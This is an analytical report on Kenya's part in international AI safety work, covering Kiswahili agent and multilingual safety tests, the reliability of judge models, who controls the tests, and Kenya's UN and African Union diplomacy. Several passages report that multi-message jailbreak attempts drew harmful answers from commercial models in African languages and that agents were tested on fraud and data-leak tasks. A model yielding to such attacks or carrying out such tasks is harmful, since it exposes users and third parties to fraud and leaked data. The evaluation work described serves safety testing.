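Two language models judged the agents, and both were unreliable in Kiswahili. The better one disagreed with the human annotators in about 38 per cent of cases, compared with an average of about 23 per cent across languages. The other disagreed in about 42 per cent, compared with an average of about 28 per cent. Disagreement was similarly high only in Telugu and Hindi.

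On leaks of sensitive information, both judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators in about 45 per cent of cases, barely better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin to decide pass or fail. A judge that failed every response would have done about as well as the better of the two, because the annotators passed only about a third.

Disagreement in Kiswahili was 5 per cent or less in the multilingual exercise, but the tasks in this one were different and harder to score, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the judges have become worse. For example, an agent might start on a harmful task and then stop to ask a question, which people tended to count as a failure and some judges as a pass. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing people, so some of the rise may be disagreement that the earlier exercise had hidden.

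Kenya AISI recommended paying for more annotators fluent in Swahili and adjusting the judge models to the language. The annotators are more urgent, because adjusting a judge model requires reliable human verdicts for comparison.

### Has anyone now tested Kiswahili safety?

The network's agent test in Kiswahili covered only part of Kiswahili safety. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources covering Hausa, Kiswahili and French. They call the test methodologically serious but warn against concluding from it that Kiswahili safety has been assessed. The test dealt with fraud and data leaks, which are not among the six kinds of content they track: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They also say it leaves the shortage of jailbreaking data "entirely untouched".

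They are right about the agent test, but their audit omits the multilingual exercise, which tested jailbreaking in Kiswahili and used Kenyan annotators. The gap is therefore somewhat smaller than they suggest, but it is still large because the multilingual exercise had no category for any of their six kinds of content. Onuoha and colleagues found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Kiswahili, only translations, although people often speak about these subjects indirectly.

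The jailbreaking result is also becoming dated. Each attempt in the multilingual exercise was a single message. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, which found that newer commercial models mostly resist translated attempts of this kind in African languages. Attempts spread over a conversation still produced harmful answers in roughly 42 to 71 per cent of cases. No published joint exercise has tested multi-message attempts in Kiswahili.

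### Who did the work

Kenya's four contributors to both exercises were Angela Kinuthia, Michael Michie, Stephanie Kasaon and Jean Wangari. The contributor lists don't give their employers. A paper on Africa by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) lists its co-author Kasaon under AI Action Lab. The name resembles that of the Imagine Tech and Action Lab, which the White House had called Kenya's equivalent of the American institute, but they may not be the same body.

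Contributors do not have to be government employees. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names five outside organisations whose researchers contributed, including a university institute and private firms. Kenya may also have used outside researchers, and a similar list from Kenya would clear up much of the confusion about Kenya AISI.

### Who controls the tests

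The most thorough study of Kenya's role is *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026). They coded what every member did in each of the three exercises, which gave 29 records because the United States did not take part in the last one. Their main distinction is between authority over design (deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score it) and authority over infrastructure (controlling the computing power, data, money and access to the models).

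Kenya has contributed tasks and languages to the network's joint tests, but it has not set the rules for any of them.

| Exercise | Kenya's part in the design | Ran models? | Access | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Low |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Annotation and language analysis | None recorded | Through the lead institute | High |
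| Agents, July 2025 | New tasks and tools, plus translation, annotation and analysis | None recorded | Through the lead institute | High |

Adan and colleagues find no documented independence for Kenya in the multilingual exercise and "minimal" independence in the agent exercise. Kenya wrote tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The public record shows no right for Kenya to rerun the tests and no terms for continued access. Kenya did get credit, with four named authors on each paper and its own section on Kiswahili.

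Low income alone doesn't explain this division of work, since Canada is rich and has no documented model runs in any exercise either. Canada translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. Japan helped lead the multilingual exercise but has no recorded model runs in the agent one. Dividing the work this way is also efficient, because using a single platform makes results easier to compare.

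Four network members contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it: Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya. Of these, only Kenya has no record of running models.

Adan and colleagues classify both of Kenya's contributions as "extractive collaboration", which seems too harsh. They use the same term for a study in which African hospitals supplied ultrasound scans and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. But Kenyan staff wrote tasks and interpreted results under their own names. The multilingual test is also more open to them than the label suggests. Its models are open-weight, and Singapore's testing software and the datasets are public, so Kenya could probably repeat the Kiswahili part if it had the computing power. That may not cost much. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in the same study, used about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time for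 its speech recognition research.

All of this rests on documents, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than anyone else's, so "none recorded" does not mean that Kenya ran nothing. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also write that Kenya AISI has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but cite no source for either.

The documents also cannot show whether Kenya wanted a different role. It may have preferred to spend its limited staff time on the language work that no other member could do as well, or it may never have had the chance to run a model. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they divided the work, which is probably the only way to find out.

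## What has Kenya done at the United Nations and in the African Union?

Kenya's most distinct contribution at the UN is a resolution on AI and the environment, which it proposed in Nairobi in December 2025. It also co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and Thigo sat on the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. A Kenyan newspaper has credited Kenya with a larger role, partly in error. In the African Union, it is hard to find a role that was Kenya's own.

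### Thigo on the UN advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the body's members on 26 October 2023, before Thigo became Kenya's envoy. Thigo was then executive director for Africa at Thunderbird, an American business school, and advised the Kenyan government on open government, according to Owori (2023) in *Kenyan technology expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI*. ECOSOC's *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, a biography on a UN website, mentions earlier work in the same field, including a tool for tracking public budgets and a platform for monitoring elections.

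Like the body's other members, Thigo served as an individual, not as Kenya's representative. Guterres chose the members from governments' nominations and a public call for candidates. Kenya may have nominated Thigo, but it is unclear which route he took.

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Thigo as "Adviser at the Government of Kenya". Six of the 39 members were African, and he was the only one of them listed with a government job. He became envoy in March 2024, so for the last six months of the body's work he was both an independent adviser to the UN and a Kenyan diplomat.

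### What the body proposed

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its final report, came out that September with seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities and risks
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society
- an exchange for comparing technical standards
- a network of centres to train people and share computing power and data
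- a global fund for countries that can't afford these things
- a framework for the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The members considered an international AI agency but did not yet recommend one. They thought governments might need one if, for example, developers came close to building systems that nobody could contain.

Much of *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, is about which countries have a say in AI governance. It found that 118 countries, including 48 of Africa's 54, had joined none of seven AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN. Kenya was one of the six African exceptions, because the seven included the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The body classed only two of the 47 consultations it listed for 2024 as African, although it also attended an OECD dialogue with the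 African Union in Europe.

Two of the proposals now exist in some form. In 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 people to three-year terms on an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and that the panel's assessments would inform a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

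It is less clear how much of this came from the advisory body. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* reported that both ideas were already in the first draft of the compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The president of the UN General Assembly (2024) circulated that draft on 1 April, five months before the advisory body's final report. The draft proposed a yearly dialogue, while the advisory body later wanted two meetings a year.

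But the body had presented an interim report to governments in January, which may have influenced the draft. OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) credits the body's recommendations with inspiring the states that adopted the Compact. That seems fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that either idea originated in the final report.

Thigo's share is even harder to establish. He was neither a co-chair nor a rapporteur. The members wrote that the final report had "many authors" and represented a majority consensus, and that nobody had to endorse every point. It would therefore be a mistake to credit him with a particular recommendation or to assume that he agreed with all seven.

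### The risks Thigo talks about

Thigo named three concerns for Kenya in a Capital FM interview that August, which allAfrica's *Government Warns Against 'Outsourcing Our Brains' to AI* (2026) reproduces.

The first was loss of human agency, which Thigo called the number one risk. "We are basically outsourcing our lives and our brains to these machines," he said. He was talking about people who stop thinking for themselves, which could happen even with a perfectly obedient system. This is different from the loss of control over AI systems that governments discussed at Bletchley.

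His second concern was that families were letting technology bring up their children, and he wanted parents to understand the technology better. He said the government was working towards a national conversation on the subject, emphasising safe use rather than bans.

The third was exclusion. Thigo expected rapid change to shut many people out of opportunities through no choice of their own. High computing costs were part of the problem, because they can make an AI service for smallholder farmers commercially impractical. He suggested that sectors share computing infrastructure to lower these costs.

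None of these is the kind of severe risk that Kenya's minister had recognised at Seoul, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. One interview for a Kenyan audience doesn't show that Thigo dismisses those dangers, and his priorities are not unusual. In May 2024 the UN surveyed about 350 experts for the advisory body. They worried most about damage to information integrity and the use of AI in war, and ranked AI systems acting autonomously in unintended ways near the bottom. African respondents were more worried overall than those from any other region. However, the survey is more than two years old, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

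### Two UN resolutions

Kenya was an early supporter of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States led. The resolution called on states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to narrow digital divides. The EU diplomatic service's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024), published on 14 March, lists Kenya among the 54 co-sponsors. Only five other African countries were on the list, which did not include Nigeria or Rwanda.

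More than 120 other states were backing the American text by the time the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, so Kenya's support was not unusual. Its timing may matter more, because Kenya sided with American AI diplomacy a month before the two countries announced their partnership in Nairobi.

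Kenya did much more for the second resolution. The UN Environment Assembly, the UN's main decision-making body on the environment, met in Nairobi from 8 to 12 December 2025. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* records that Kenya tabled a resolution there on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, and that Armenia, the EU and its member states co-sponsored it. The resolution asks the UN Environment Programme to report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment* describes it as the first of its kind, but Kenya is a founding member of the coalition, so the source is not neutral.

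Kenya had wanted a stronger text. Citizen Digital's *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* described a draft that covered the whole life of an AI system, from raw material extraction through manufacturing and energy use to disposal. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected and forced the removal of references to water and energy consumption. This fits the assessment of EU officials, who found the final version less ambitious than they had hoped but thought it gave the Environment Programme a clear mandate.

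Opoku says the Programme's report will cover topics ranging from energy and water to minerals and electronic waste. If Orwongo's account of the negotiations is right, governments removed the references to energy and water, though the Programme may well choose to cover all of these topics anyway.

Thigo was prominent in the campaign for the resolution. Orwongo (2025) called his leadership pivotal in *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role*, but the article reads more like a tribute than a report. We would need an account from the negotiators to know how much he contributed to the result. Kenya also tabled resolutions on sport and antimicrobial resistance at the same session, and the Assembly adopted both. Kenya would probably have sponsored resolutions actively even without a technology envoy, though perhaps not on AI.

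### Who led the talks on the Global Digital Compact?

Kenya did not co-facilitate the negotiations with Sweden, although Orwongo wrote in a January 2026 article that it did. Co-facilitators are the ambassadors who run the talks and prepare the drafts, so the role would have been a considerable achievement.

UN documents name countries other than Kenya as leaders of the Global Digital Compact negotiations. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page lists Rwanda and Sweden as the first pair, from October 2022. Francis (2023), then president of the General Assembly, wrote to member states that he had appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia on 10 October 2023. Those two, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, led the negotiations on the text that world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024. An African country therefore helped lead the talks throughout, first Rwanda and then Zambia.

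Orwongo also credits Kenya with helping to establish the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but doesn't describe anything Kenya did. The claim may rest on Thigo's place on the advisory body. Kenya may also have argued for the panel and the Dialogue in the negotiations, as any member state could, so this claim is unproven, unlike the claim about the Compact, which is wrong.

### The African Union's strategy

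The Continental AI Strategy is the African Union's common plan for AI. The Union launched it in June 2024, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Opoku dates the strategy's endorsement to July.

The strategy is mainly about development. CIPIT finds that both it and Kenya's national strategy aim to use AI for social and economic growth, and prioritise health, agriculture, education, finance and public services. Both also call for better infrastructure, skills, datasets and research. Risk comes under governance, which includes a commitment to ethical use and the aim of flexible laws that can deal with AI's dangers. CIPIT's comparison does not mention testing frontier AI, the Network's main work.

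CIPIT concludes that this alignment makes Kenya "a significant stakeholder and contributor" in African AI, but that doesn't follow. Kenya began work on its national strategy in April 2024 and launched it in March 2025, so its drafters had months to take account of the Union's text. Most governments also want AI to improve their hospitals and schools, so two strategies could agree on that without either influencing the other.

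On this evidence, Kenya has no distinct role in the African Union's Continental AI Strategy beyond being a member state and having a compatible national strategy. Individual Kenyans may have helped draft the continental strategy, but neither CIPIT nor Opoku names any.

Kenya's strategy also includes the competitive goals of becoming Africa's leading AI hub and a net exporter of AI technology and services. Other African governments may share the Union's goals but not want Kenya to become the leading hub.

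### Does Kenya speak for Africa?

Formally, Kenya represents only itself in the Network, where the EU has a seat but the African Union does not. The July 2025 member list of the panel that advises Bengio on the International AI Safety Report also includes the EU, along with the UN and the OECD, but not the African Union. Three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are on that panel, while Kenya is the only African member of the Network.

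Kenya's work can still be useful to its neighbours. People also speak Swahili in Tanzania, Uganda and elsewhere in the region, so a fault that Kenyan evaluators find in a model's Swahili affects them too. But to represent Africa, Kenya would have to ask other governments what they wanted tested and tell them what the Network found, and it is unclear whether it does either.

Elsewhere in Africa, the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), they propose a laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure. John Kamara, the head of AICE Africa, wants the continent to rely less on outsiders to evaluate the technology it uses.

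That is close to what a Kenyan institute might do, and unlike Kenya AISI, the centre has a known host. But it is at an early stage. It will begin with the standards authority's internal operations, the laboratory is only a proposal, and any certification service will have to wait for validated methods and qualified staff. The centre's founders plan a regional summit in July 2027. Kenya could share with them what its evaluators learned about writing test tasks and checking automated judges.

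Njaaga reported in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* (October 2026) that the Africa Public Interest AI Council would advise African governments on technology rules, public participation, local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy. The council is hardly a rival to Kenya in testing, but it could become one as a source of advice on what African countries should want from AI governance.

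### The planned declaration on AI safety

Kenya's next project is a declaration on AI safety that it is preparing with Australia, the United Kingdom and others. In September 2026, Capital FM presented the declaration as part of an African initiative but named no African partner. Other African governments may be involved, but if they aren't, the declaration will be hard to describe as African.

The announcement included no draft, full list of parties or signing date, and it is unclear whether a text has appeared since. Kenya signed a separate joint declaration with Anthropic five days later.

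The focus on children matches one of Thigo's three concerns, and it may be easier to agree on than frontier risks. It would also move Kenya away from the Network's work so far, since none of the published joint tests was about children.

### Is Kenya a model for Africa?

Opoku calls Kenya's rise a masterclass in strategic positioning. Kenya appointed an envoy and, Opoku argues, also secured places on the bodies that shape global norms and used its position as a host to set the agenda. Opoku believes other African countries could do the same, and warns that without an envoy they will keep sending generalist diplomats who lack the technical knowledge to shape the discussion.

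Thigo joined the UN advisory body five months before the envoy's office existed, so the office can't have won him that place, and the place did not belong to Kenya. Kenya co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution in the same month that Thigo became envoy, so the office had little time to influence that decision.

The environment resolution is better evidence for Opoku's argument because it came well after the appointment and Kenya chose the subject itself. But the UN Environment Programme has its headquarters in Nairobi and the Environment Assembly meets there, so few African governments could copy that part of the method.

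The Global Digital Compact fits Opoku's argument poorly. Rwanda and Zambia each helped lead negotiations among all UN member states through their ambassadors in New York. By Opoku's account, Kenya was the first African country to appoint a technology envoy, and it did so after Rwanda and Zambia had been chosen. Traditional diplomacy evidently still works, at least for running a negotiation. Technical knowledge probably matters more in a body like the Network, where members have to discuss how to test a model.

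Opoku also cites Thigo's two consecutive appearances on Apolitical's list of leading figures in government AI as a sign that Kenya has reached "peer status". Being on such a list shows that people in the field know Thigo, but it isn't evidence that Kenya changed any government's position. Opoku also has a stake in the argument as the founder of the African AI Governance Index, which the article promotes as the way for other countries to learn from Kenya.

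The article's most useful advice is about evidence. Opoku recalls that M-Pesa, the mobile money service launched in Kenya in 2007, became a model for other countries partly because researchers studied it carefully. One study, by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack, estimated that it had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty. Governments that want to copy Kenya's AI diplomacy have much less evidence to work from. They would need to know what the envoy's office costs, how many people it employs and who works for Kenya AISI.
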